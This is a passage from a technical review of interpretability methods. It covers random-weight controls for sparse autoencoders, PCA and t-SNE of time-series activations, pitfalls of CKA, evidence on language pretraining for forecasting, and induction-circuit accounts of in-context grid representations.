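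Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, distinguished a trained GPT-2 from an untrained one by measuring how consistently autoencoders learn the same directions. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the autoencoder's random starting weights, and counted a direction as reappearing in another run if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of the directions reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. With an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable directions fell sharply, even though the automatic explanations could still score highly.

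This supports the commenters' view that the scoring was at fault. It also shows that the autoencoders depend on something training adds to the activations, although we can't tell what a direction means from reproducibility alone.

### Stable regions

Some properties of activation space are hard to see in an untrained model at all. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again, replacing $A$ with a point on the straight line from $A$ to $B$, and measured how far the final activation moved:

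$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A)) \rVert, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $F$ stands for the remaining layers. If the output changes at a steady rate, the relative distance $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ rises linearly with a slope of 1. If the output changes only in a narrow stretch in the middle, the curve is flat, then steep, then flat again. The steep part would have a slope of about 10 if the change were confined to a tenth of the range of $\alpha$.

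With 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, untrained OLMo models gave nearly straight lines. The curves became steeper with training and were steeper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where small changes to the activation hardly affect the output. In a few hand-written examples, two prompts that differed only in their last word gave a sharp jump when those words were "very" and "in", but an almost straight line when they were "mist" and "dust", which suggests that similar prompts share a region.

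They also drew a flat slice through activation space containing three real activations, and coloured each point by how similar its output was to the outputs from those three. The colours blended smoothly early in training, but later formed solid blocks with sharp borders. The slice reverses a linear projection by mapping points in the plane to full activations. Its borders show where the model's output changes, so they cannot come from a plotting method that rearranges the points. The group saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

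### Embeddings that become ordered

Training also creates order in the embeddings examined in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025). Tao and Barkeshli trained transformers from scratch to predict the output of pseudorandom number generators, which follow a fixed rule but produce numbers that look random. In the main example, each output was an eight-digit binary number (0 to 255 in decimal), and the generator rotated the digits before outputting them.

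PCA of the trained embeddings arranged the numbers by their binary digits. The first component varied with the number of zeros, and the second with the number of separate runs of zeros. Numbers that are rotations of one another, such as 15 (00001111), 30 (00011110) and 135 (10000111), fell into the same cluster. The transformer received each number as a single token, so it had no direct access to the digits.

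Tao and Barkeshli moved a trained model to a larger generator with 512 possible outputs, keeping the 256 existing embeddings and initializing the other 256 at random. On a PCA plot, the new embeddings had no visible order at first but gradually joined the arrangement of the old ones. In a model trained on several kinds of generator at once, the embeddings instead formed two broad bands, so the order depends on what a model has to predict.

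The first four components explain only about 15% of the variance, half of what ten components explained in the random transformers trained on stories. The first explains 5.1%, which is small but more than the roughly 0.9% expected for 256 independent random vectors with 1,024 coordinates. The match with the binary digits is stronger evidence of structure, because the digits come from the generator's rule and not from the plot.

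### Which control removes which explanation

An untrained model is one of several random controls, each of which keeps some features of the original analysis and destroys others. If a pattern disappears under a control, the features that the control kept were not enough to produce it.

| Control | What it keeps | Explanation it removes if the pattern disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | The architecture and the text | The input and the architecture produce the pattern without training |
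| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | The same, plus the sizes of the trained weights | Larger or more uneven weights produce the pattern, however they are arranged |
| Random tokens in a pretrained model | The trained weights, the vocabulary and the positions | Individual tokens or positions produce the pattern, whatever the text says |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the projection method | The method could find a match for any set of labels |

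Shuffling the trained weights is a useful control because training changes their size. Heap and colleagues found that models with re-randomised weights resembled the pretrained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, and suggest weight size as the reason. Their method draws new weights from a Gaussian, which loses any extreme values, whereas shuffling keeps every value. Shuffling would also be a useful control for stable regions. Janiak and colleagues compared trained models with the same models before training, so larger weights could account for some of the sharpening.

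Random tokens test whether the pattern depends on the text. Drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary also changes token frequencies, so shuffling the tokens of a real text is a better test of word order. The noise control also removes token identity. Its near-chance scores show that trained weights alone are not enough for an autoencoder to find latents that are easy to explain.

Comparing real labels with shuffled ones is important when the projection is fitted using labels. A linear projection can usually separate 100 activations with 4,096 coordinates into any two groups, even groups chosen at random, so perfect separation of those 100 points is not evidence that the activations encode the labels. Researchers should compare real and shuffled labels on activations that were not used to fit the projection.

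Researchers can also randomise the analysis tool instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on pretrained models but froze some of the autoencoders' parts at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of editing facts in the model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. In simulated data with 3,200 known directions, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance.

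*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applies this control to its own result. An autoencoder detected the effect of fine-tuning (further training on example answers) at 15.9 standard deviations from the normal variation between training runs. When random directions replaced the autoencoder's learned ones, the figure was 16.4. Fine-tuning did change the model, but detecting the change did not require the learned directions.

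Two controls can also give conflicting results. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests several scores on autoencoders for image models. One score, CKNNA, fell when random numbers replaced the activations, as it should. But it was higher for an untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones, a fault that the first control alone would not have revealed.

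## Waveforms in a pretrained transformer and in one trained from scratch

Comparing a pretrained model with an untrained one shows what training adds, but not whether different training would have added the same thing. Testing that requires a model with the same architecture, trained from random weights on only the task under study. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with time series in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 28 layers, to forecast series of numbers, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. They then gave the models simple waves and plotted the activations. The two trained models looked very different under PCA but much alike under t-SNE.

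### From a wave to tokens

The study covers four versions of the model:

| Model | Starting weights | Training on time series |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Random | None |
| Pretrained | Qwen's, from training on text | None |
| Fine-tuned | Qwen's, from training on text | Yes |
| Trained from scratch | Random | Yes |

To turn each series into tokens, Roger and colleagues rescaled it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, clipped it to the range from −5 to 5, and divided that range into 1,024 equal bins. They assigned the first token in Qwen's vocabulary to the lowest bin, the second to the next bin, and so on. These are ordinary text tokens, so the pretrained model receives a wave as a repeating string of unrelated text fragments. There is no reason for neighbouring bins to have similar embeddings before fine-tuning.

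The five synthetic signals are each 512 steps long:

- a sine wave that repeats every 64 steps
- a square wave with the same period
- a sawtooth wave with the same period
- a sum of two sine waves, with periods of 64 and 17 steps
- a rising line with a small oscillation every 80 steps

The researchers dropped the first five positions to reduce the effect of attention sinks, which left 507 activations of 1,024 coordinates each. They fitted PCA separately for each model and signal, so only the shapes and variance shares can be compared between plots.

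### The same sine wave under PCA and t-SNE

| | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| PCA plot of the sine wave | Tangled loops that vary by layer | Nearly the same clean arc in every layer |
| Variance in two components, layers 8, 13 and 18 | 25–41% | 72–73% |
| Variance in two components, all 28 layers | 17–49% | 67–79% |
| Variance in two components, all five signals, layer 13 | 34–98% | 62–92% |
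| t-SNE plot of periodic signals, layer 13 | Smooth curve ordered by phase | Smooth curve ordered by phase |

A share of 72–73% is unremarkable on its own, since two components explain 76% of the variance in a long random walk. The colours on the plots are better evidence because they mark each point's phase (its place in the 64-step cycle), and a random walk would not keep returning to the same place every 64 steps.

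The contrast between the two models also depends on the signal. Their ranges overlap across the five signals, and the fine-tuned model has the highest share (98%), so training from scratch doesn't always give simpler pictures.

Roger and colleagues ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 30, which probably helped produce smooth curves. Only about eight positions share each phase, so a point's roughly 30 effective neighbours have to include positions at nearby phases, and t-SNE joins the phases into a curve. At a perplexity of 5, it might have drawn separate clumps.

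During fine-tuning, the pretrained model's complicated paths turned into more orderly loops between about steps 256 and 1,024. In the model trained from scratch, clean arcs appeared in all layers together by step 2,048.

### Phase coherence

The study also measures periodicity without a projection. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the activations at positions $i$ and $j$ in the full 1,024-dimensional space, and let $P$ be the period. Two positions have the same phase if they leave the same remainder when divided by $P$. Phase coherence is

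$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\text{mean of } d_{ij} \text{ over pairs with the same phase}}{\text{mean of } d_{ij} \text{ over all pairs}}.$$

The ratio is near 1 when positions with the same phase are no closer together than any others, and near 0 when they almost coincide. The researchers plot 1 minus this ratio, so higher values on their graph mean stronger periodicity.

On the sine wave, the model that started from pretrained weights already scored high at the first training step, while the one that started from random weights scored near zero, then changed abruptly around step 300. Consistent with this, the t-SNE maps show periodic structure in the pretrained weights from the first step. However, Roger and colleagues describe the pretrained model's paths in the PCA plots as unstructured, although they note that its square-wave plot already resembles the one after fine-tuning.

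These results are compatible, because a repeating path can spread over too many dimensions to show in a two-dimensional plot. The sine wave takes at most 33 different values, since it passes through all but the highest and lowest twice per cycle. The path would spread out this way if each value's token had its own vector, all the vectors were perpendicular and equally long, and the activation depended only on that token.

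1. Positions with the same phase would have the same token and therefore identical activations. Phase coherence would be 0, the best possible score.
2. The 33 vectors would span 32 dimensions after centring, with nearly equal variance in each.
3. The first two components would explain only about 2/32, or 6%, of the variance. The PCA plot would show a path jumping between points in no visible order.

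This example also shows that phase coherence can be high without any representation of a cycle. It gets a perfect score because equal phases carry identical tokens. Any model that preserves the identity of the current token will score well on a sine wave.

The untrained model is evidence against the simplest form of this objection, because it received the same repeating tokens and still scored near zero. But with random weights, variation from the context may outweigh the token's own contribution by the middle layers, while pretrained weights may preserve that contribution. The comparison shows that pretraining matters, but not whether it adds a representation of the cycle or just a better record of the current token.

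Shuffling the wave would help to show whether token identity alone explains the score, because a shuffled wave contains each token just as often but has no cycle. If positions with the same token are as close together as they were in the original wave, token identity is enough. The signal with two frequencies allows another test, because its full period is 64 × 17 = 1,088 steps, more than twice the signal's length. Positions 64 steps apart have the same phase in the slower wave but usually carry different tokens.

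### Value or phase

The arcs in the PCA plots may represent the wave's value, and the loops its phase. A sine wave has the same value at a phase of 45 degrees, on the way up, as at 135 degrees, on the way down. If activations depend smoothly on the value alone, they move along an open curve and back in each cycle, and PCA is likely to show an arc. If they depend on the phase, they go around a loop. The table shows the simplest version of each.

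| Step in the cycle | Phase | Value | Point on an arc (value, value²) | Point on a circle (sine, cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 8 | 45° | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 16 | 90° | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 24 | 135° | 0.71 | (0.71, 0.5) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 32 | 180° | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

Steps 8 and 24 coincide on the arc but are far apart on the circle. The model trained from scratch may therefore represent mainly the signal's value, while the fine-tuned model represents its phase. Roger and colleagues instead conclude that both models encode phase, one with a simple geometry and the other with a richer geometry.

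They could be right even if the arcs follow the value. The next value of a sine wave depends on whether the wave is rising or falling, so a model that forecasts it well must distinguish the two somewhere. The two plotted components leave out more than a quarter of the variance, and a loop can look like an arc when the plot omits its second direction.

Comparing rising and falling points of equal value would show whether the activations represent the wave's phase as well as its value. For each token, a researcher can divide the average distance in the full space between a rising and a falling position by the average distance between two positions on the same side of the wave. A ratio near 1 would mean the activations represent only the value, and a ratio well above 1 would mean they also represent the phase. Both positions in every pair have the same token, so token identity cannot affect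 the result.

The square wave allows a stricter test. It has only two values, so 32 positions in a row carry the same token, and any order among them must come from the context. A sawtooth wave doesn't allow this test, because each of its values occurs at only one phase.

### Centred kernel alignment

Roger and colleagues also compared the two trained models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way of comparing neural networks. Put one model's activations in a matrix $X$ and the other's in $Y$, with one row per position and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

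$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner products between all pairs of positions in the first model, and $YY^\top$ holds those in the second. CKA treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1.

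Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along one direction doesn't. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a useful measure has to be sensitive to such stretching. They proved that if no invertible linear transformation changes a measure, it gives the same result for all full-rank representations when there are at least as many coordinates as data points. The waveform study meets this condition, with 1,024 coordinates and 507 positions.

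At layer 13, CKA between the two trained models ranged from 0.855 to 0.988 across the five signals. The researchers conclude that the models recover nearly the same geometry, up to rotation and scaling. If the geometries were identical up to rotation and scaling, their PCA plots would differ only in scale and orientation.

CKA can be this high even when most of the variance in one model has no counterpart in the other, because it gives the largest components the most weight. Suppose two models share only their first component, which holds 64% of the variance in one and 28% in the other. Their second components hold 8% and 5%, and the rest of the variance spreads evenly over 100 further directions in each. CKA is then

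$$\frac{0.64\times 0.28}{0.646\times 0.292} \approx 0.95,$$

where the numbers in the denominator are the square roots of the summed squared shares. One PCA plot could show an arc and the other a loop, although the score is within the reported range.

Shared tokens can also raise CKA. Suppose we look up each wave's tokens in two untrained embedding tables with 1,024 random coordinates per token. Each table gives repeated tokens the same vector and different tokens nearly perpendicular vectors, so the two matrices of inner products almost match. CKA is about 0.97 for the sine wave, about 0.94 for the sawtooth and 1 for the square wave, even though the tables contain nothing about waves. The trained models transform their embeddings through many layers, so shared tokens didn't guarantee them scores this high. Still, scores in this range are weak evidence that the models learned the same geometry.

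Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found the same problem with images. They made two random networks, each by adding large random numbers to all the weights of a pretrained image classifier. The first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 images, higher than the 0.95 between the pretrained classifier and a fine-tuned copy. When they subtracted the part of each similarity matrix that they could predict from the images, the scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

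Increasing the number of coordinates relative to the number of data points can also inflate CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this raises the scores of even unrelated representations. If the variance were spread evenly over all 1,024 coordinates, two unrelated sets of 507 activations would score about 1,024/(1,024 + 507), or 0.67. The trained models' variance is much more concentrated, so the effect on their scores is probably smaller.

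Gröger and colleagues propose shuffling the rows of one matrix many times to see what scores arise by chance. In the waveform study, shuffling would break up the matching tokens and the matching phases at the same time, so it wouldn't separate their effects. Running the same waves through two untrained models would be a better baseline, but the study doesn't report one.

### Similar maps and equivalent functions

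Roger and colleagues conclude from the similar t-SNE maps that the two models have "functionally equivalent" representations. The maps alone don't establish this, because t-SNE can produce the same map from data with very different relative distances.

More generally, networks with similar activations don't always compute similar functions, or vice versa. For example, a network with two linear layers computes $h = W_1x$ and then outputs $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged but changes the activations from $h$ to $Ah$, which can have a quite different shape. Conversely, two networks can have the same $h$ but different outputs if their $W_2$ matrices differ.

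Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this freedom in two-layer linear networks and in simulations of nonlinear ones. They found that networks could have similar representations but different functions, or similar functions but different representations. Networks that performed well on new data still had this freedom, but robustness to noise in the weights limited it.

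*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. But it defines representational similarity by how well the input can be reconstructed from each representation. This is a much stricter condition than having similar distances or neighbourhoods, and neither t-SNE nor CKA tests for it.

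To compare the waveform models directly, a researcher could fit a linear map from layer 13 of the fine-tuned model to layer 13 of the model trained from scratch, feed the converted activations into the latter model's remaining layers, and measure the forecasting error on new series. If the error hardly changed, the fine-tuned model's activations would contain the information those layers use.

### Effective rank

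The effective rank on real data shows the same contrast as the PCA plots. Roger and colleagues calculated it from 10,000 time-series windows, leaving out the first position, and averaged it over the 28 layers. In the model trained from scratch, it fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. In the fine-tuned model, it fell from about 50 to about 27.

The layers differ in ways these averages don't show. Training from scratch lowered the effective rank throughout the network. Fine-tuning lowered it in the early and late layers but raised it in roughly layers 8 to 17, which include the layer shown in most of the waveform plots. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning reuses the language model's middle layers. The model lost much of its ability to predict text during fine-tuning, and its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to about 25.

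A low effective rank doesn't mean the activations are more useful. *When, Not How Much* (2026) compares six models pretrained on time series with copies that have random weights, by fitting simple predictors to their activations. Pretraining lowered the effective rank most in Timer, but Timer's pretrained activations did better than those of its random-weight copy on only one of five datasets. In Chronos-Bolt, the effective rank fell by a similar amount, and the pretrained activations did better on all five.

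### Reading text as a time series

Roger and colleagues also looked for time-series patterns in the pretrained model's response to ordinary text. They used a linear probe, a linear map fitted to a model's activations, and trained it as follows:

1. Run 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through the model without changing its weights. For each token, join the activations from all 28 layers into one vector of 28,672 numbers.
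2. Use the probe to turn each vector into a single number, so that each passage becomes a series of 512 numbers. Rescale the series to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Find the closest match among 128 real time series, drawn at random from a bank of 10,000, and adjust the probe to bring the passage's series closer to it. A penalty discourages different passages from producing series with the same mix of frequencies.

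After training, the researchers matched each passage with the closest series in the whole bank and counted the distinct matches. They repeated the test with random weights and with random tokens.

| Weights | Input | Distinct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Text | 686 |
| Random | Text | 54 |
| Pretrained | Random tokens | 4 |

They conclude that diverse, realistic series require both pretrained weights and meaningful text. The figure of 54 conflicts with the study's appendix, which averages the error of the best 200 distinct matches for random weights with text. That average requires at least 200 such matches, so the gap in diversity may be much smaller than the main result suggests.

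The pretrained model's matches were still better. For the best 200 matches, its mean squared error was 0.441, compared with 0.971 for random weights. When two series have mean 0 and variance 1, the error equals $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is their correlation, so the average correlations were about 0.78 and 0.51. On 1,000 new passages, the pretrained model's average error rose only from 0.67 to 0.72, so the probe had not just memorised its training text.

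The test is lenient in one respect, because the probe's output could match any of 10,000 real series. The random tokens also changed the word frequencies, so shuffled passages would be a better control.

The researchers then used the passages to forecast 500 real series. For each one, they found the passage whose series best matched the first half and used the second half of that passage's series as the prediction. The mean squared error was 16% lower than when repeating the last known value. But the passages gave the better forecast in only 37% of cases, so the average gain came from large improvements in a minority of cases.

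### Removing parts of the model

These measurements don't show whether the model uses this structure, so Roger and colleagues tested that with ablation. They used a version of Qwen in which they had trained only the input embeddings and the output layer, leaving all 28 transformer layers with their pretrained weights. They set the output of each of the 476 attention heads and MLPs to zero, one at a time, and measured the forecasting loss on periodic and non-periodic series.

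One attention head and the MLP in layer 1 mattered most for periodic series. Removing the head raised the loss by 4.50 and removing the MLP raised it by 5.75, but removing both raised it by 15.50, more than the sum of the two. On non-periodic series, removing both raised it by only 2.38. These results are evidence that the forecasts depend on parts of the network that learned only from text.

The ablation result is not evidence that the model uses the loops in the PCA plots. Testing that would mean moving an activation around the loop and checking whether the forecast shifts to the corresponding phase. The ablated parts also do more than track cycles, since removing the top five raised the loss on Wikipedia text by an average of 4.53 nats per token, a very large increase. The most affected passages often, but not always, contained repetitive structures such as award lists. The researchers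 call the evidence preliminary.

They also acknowledge that they used one model, one collection of time series and one way of turning numbers into tokens. All runs used the same random seed, so the study can't show how much the arcs vary between models trained from different random starts.

### Does language pretraining help forecasting?

The arcs and loops eventually led to similar forecasts. After 128 training steps, the fine-tuned model scored 49.5 on a standard measure of forecasting error, compared with 151.8 for the model trained from scratch. By step 4,096, their errors were about the same. Roger and colleagues conclude that pretraining speeds up learning without changing the final result.

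*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that three of the same researchers worked on, found that pretraining gave a lasting advantage. It used T5, a different language model, in sizes from 60 million to 770 million parameters. The randomly initialised models stopped improving early, while the pretrained ones kept improving until the end of training. Better language skills did not always help. A T5 model further trained to follow instructions did worse than the ordinary pretrained one throughout, and worse than the randomly initialised one for the first 6 million training tokens.

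In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) present the sharpest challenge to language pretraining. They took three published forecasting methods built on GPT-2 or LLaMA and removed the language model or replaced it with a single attention or transformer layer. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one simplified version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for one method, 22 of 26 for another and 19 of 26 for the third. Neither replacing the pretrained weights with random ones nor shuffling the input series changed performance.

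In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply that such tests were too small and used too little of the language model. They trained GPT-2 systems on 55 datasets together and tested them on ten of these and on seven new ones. In the version with frozen GPT-2 layers, pretrained weights beat random weights on all 17 test datasets. But a system without GPT-2 also beat random weights on all 17. The frozen random layers made forecasts worse, so beating them is only weak evidence that pretraining helps.

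The version with frozen pretrained weights beat both the one with random weights and the one without GPT-2 on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones. Its advantage was greatest on data whose statistical properties changed over time. On NASDAQ share data, which the models had not trained on, the mean squared error was 0.735 with pretrained weights, 1.955 with random weights and 1.854 without GPT-2. When Qiu and colleagues also trained the GPT-2 layers, even the randomly initialized version beat the one without GPT-2 on most datasets.

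Kumavat, Brunner and Flouris (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting*, also found that frozen pretrained GPT-2 layers beat frozen random ones, with errors of 0.229 versus 0.322 on one dataset and 1.259 versus 2.050 on another. They take this as evidence that language training produces reusable ways of processing sequences. But part of the gap may exist because frozen random layers increase the error, and testing a version without GPT-2 would show how much.

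Removing the language model can also mislead researchers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that this test doesn't isolate the contribution of language pretraining if they change the encoder, the preprocessing or the tuning at the same time.

Even pretraining on time series can add little. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests seven such models on classification by freezing their weights and training a separate classifier on their output. Pretrained weights improved accuracy over random ones by an average of 2.58 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for only one model.

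## Words placed on a grid by the prompt

A prompt can define a structure that a model never met in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for in-context learning of representations), placed 16 unrelated words on a 4-by-4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over them. The prompt never mentioned a grid, but a PCA plot of the words' activations came to look like one. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the prompt, and that this allows it to perform the task. Other researchers accept that the grid appears in the plot but dispute whether the model uses it.

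### The task and the picture

Each word, such as *apple*, *bird*, *sand* or *opera*, is a single token. Two words are neighbours if they are adjacent in a row or column. The walk moves to a random neighbour at every step, and the prompt is the list of words visited. The researchers call the task in-context graph tracing, where a graph is a set of items with links between some of them.

The model has to predict the next word. Its accuracy at step $t$ is the total probability it gives to the neighbours $\mathcal{N}(w_t)$ of the current word $w_t$:

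$$\mathrm{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(w_t)} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_t).$$

A word has three neighbours on average, so spreading the probability evenly over all 16 words would score about 0.19.

Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and ran PCA on the 16 means. Early in the prompt, the plot for layer 26 (of 32) had no visible order. After enough steps, words that were neighbours on the grid lay next to each other in the plot, and the lines between them formed a lattice. The same happened with words on a ring and on a hexagonal grid, and in several other Llama and Gemma models.

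### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues also measured the match between the activations and the grid without a projection. Let $h_i$ be the class mean of word $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The Dirichlet energy is

$$E(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2.$$

The energy is low when neighbouring words on the grid have similar activations. Shrinking all the vectors also lowers it, so researchers often divide it by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words. For 16 equidistant vectors, this normalised energy is 0.2, because 48 of the 240 ordered pairs are neighbours. For a perfectly even flat grid, it is 0.0375.

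A low energy also affects what PCA shows. In the argument for this, the class means are a sum of patterns. Each pattern $u_k$ assigns one number to every word and has a strength $\sigma_k$.

1. The total energy splits into separate contributions: $E(H) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\,E(u_k)$.
2. Giving every word the same vector would bring the energy to zero. To exclude this, the theorem requires several patterns to have at least certain strengths, all different.
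3. The cheapest arrangement gives the greatest strength to the pattern with the lowest energy. That is the constant pattern, which has the same number everywhere and an energy of zero. The next greatest strengths go to the smoothest patterns that remain.
4. PCA subtracts the mean, which removes the constant pattern. The first two components are therefore the next two smoothest patterns.

On a 4-by-4 grid, one of these patterns has the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92 from left to right, and the other has the same values from top to bottom. Both are half-cosines, like the first principal component of a random walk. Plotting each grid position with its two values as coordinates reproduces the grid's layout.

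The measured components matched these patterns, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.93 to 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal grid. This rules out the possibility that the lattice is an artifact of PCA. However, the theorem assumes that the energy is at its minimum, so it can't explain why a transformer would lower it.

The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict, but the same timing could arise if separate processes lowered the energy and produced the predictions.

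They also tested whether the model might just remember which words followed which. In their simplest baseline, the model succeeds once the current word has appeared before. If each of $n$ words is equally likely at each step, the probability that a given word has appeared after $l$ steps is $1 - ((n-1)/n)^l$. For 25 words, this is 64% after 25 steps and 98% after 100. The model's actual accuracy rose slowly and then steeply, which didn't fit this baseline or a version that required two earlier appearances.

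This rules out a perfect copier, but an imperfect one might need many examples. On the hexagonal grids, the model generally did worse than both baselines, so those results give little evidence of anything more powerful than copying. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reuses the word grid as a benchmark and treats the copying curves more cautiously, as showing when copying first becomes possible.

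### A new order for the days of the week

The 16 words had no prior relationship, so Park and colleagues also tested strongly related words, the days of the week, which pretrained models already arrange in a circle. The researchers placed the days on a new ring in shuffled order and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it.

At layer 21, the first two components still showed the days of the week in their usual order around a circle, so lines between neighbours in the new order crossed the circle and formed a star. On components 3 and 4, the same lines formed a ring. The energy in those two components also fell as the prompt grew longer, which is stronger evidence than the ring. Seven class means span only six dimensions, so the search for a second ring had only four dimensions left after the first two components.

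The model's predictions followed the ordinary week at first and the new order later. The components with the most variance therefore showed the order the model no longer used in its answers, and a standard two-dimensional plot would have made it look as if the prompt had no effect. In a milder case, with unrelated words in Llama 3.2 1B, the ring appeared on components 2 and 3.

### Induction circuits

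Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the grid and proposed a simpler account of it. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated sequence. If *bird* followed *apple* earlier in the text, the circuit predicts *bird* the next time *apple* appears. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes the steps:

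1. At *bird*, a previous-token head attends to the position just before it and adds a record to the residual stream that this position follows *apple*.
2. When *apple* appears again, an induction head in a later layer looks for positions whose record matches the current word. It finds *bird*.
3. The induction head copies *bird* forward, which raises its probability as the next word.

The circuit works regardless of what the tokens mean. On a random walk it never gives a wrong answer, because every word that has followed *apple* is one of its neighbours. The grid allows 48 moves, counting each direction separately, so a walk of 1,400 steps makes each move about 29 times. The circuit can then recall all the neighbours and divide the probability among them without any information about rows or columns.

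To find these heads, Arditi fed the model sequences of 32 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. An induction head attends from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence, and a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each pattern, set the outputs of the top ones to zero, and repeated the grid task.

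| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid on the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Removing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85, while removing only the top two previous-token heads brought it below 0.60. Without the induction heads, accuracy still rose as the prompt grew longer, but without the previous-token heads it levelled off.

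In the middle row of the table, the grid survived while accuracy fell by more than half, so a grid in the class means is not enough for good predictions. Neither ablation removed the grid while leaving accuracy high, which would have shown that the model doesn't need the grid.

The two ablations aren't independent tests either, since induction heads rely on the records that previous-token heads write. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) measures this dependence in other models on a synthetic copying task. Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B reduced correct copying from 4.05% to zero, while removing matched random heads left it at 4.40%. OLMo 1B gave a similar result. In OLMoE, removing the random heads also reduced correct copying, from 4.80% to 1.30%.

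The ablations support a weaker claim than Arditi's conference abstract, which describes performance on the task as "fully explained" by induction circuits. Accuracies of 0.40 and 0.30 are still well above chance. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 might account for the remaining accuracy, but so might another mechanism.

### Why mixing neighbours draws a grid

Arditi suggests that the grid is a side effect of the previous-token heads. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix some of a neighbour's vector into each activation. The class mean of *apple* then contains *apple* plus an average of its neighbours. Arditi simulated this with 16 random vectors $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers, using a single step of mixing:

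$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e_j.$$

PCA showed a shapeless cloud before this step and a clear 4-by-4 grid after it. This is because the eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between the vectors give the words' positions on each principal component.

1. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular. After scaling them to length 1, their matrix of inner products is close to the identity matrix $I$.
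2. Let $P$ be the matrix that replaces each word's value with the average over its neighbours. The mixing step multiplies the stacked vectors by $I + P$, so the new matrix of inner products is approximately $(I+P)(I+P)^\top$.
3. Take a pattern $u$ that assigns a number to each word, and suppose that averaging over neighbours only rescales it, so that $Pu = \lambda u$. Mixing then multiplies the pattern by $1 + \lambda$. If all words had equally many neighbours, its variance would grow by a factor of $(1+\lambda)^2$.
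4. For a smooth pattern, each word's value is close to its neighbours' average, so $\lambda$ is near 1 and the variance almost quadruples. For a chessboard of +1s and −1s, $\lambda = -1$ and the pattern cancels out.
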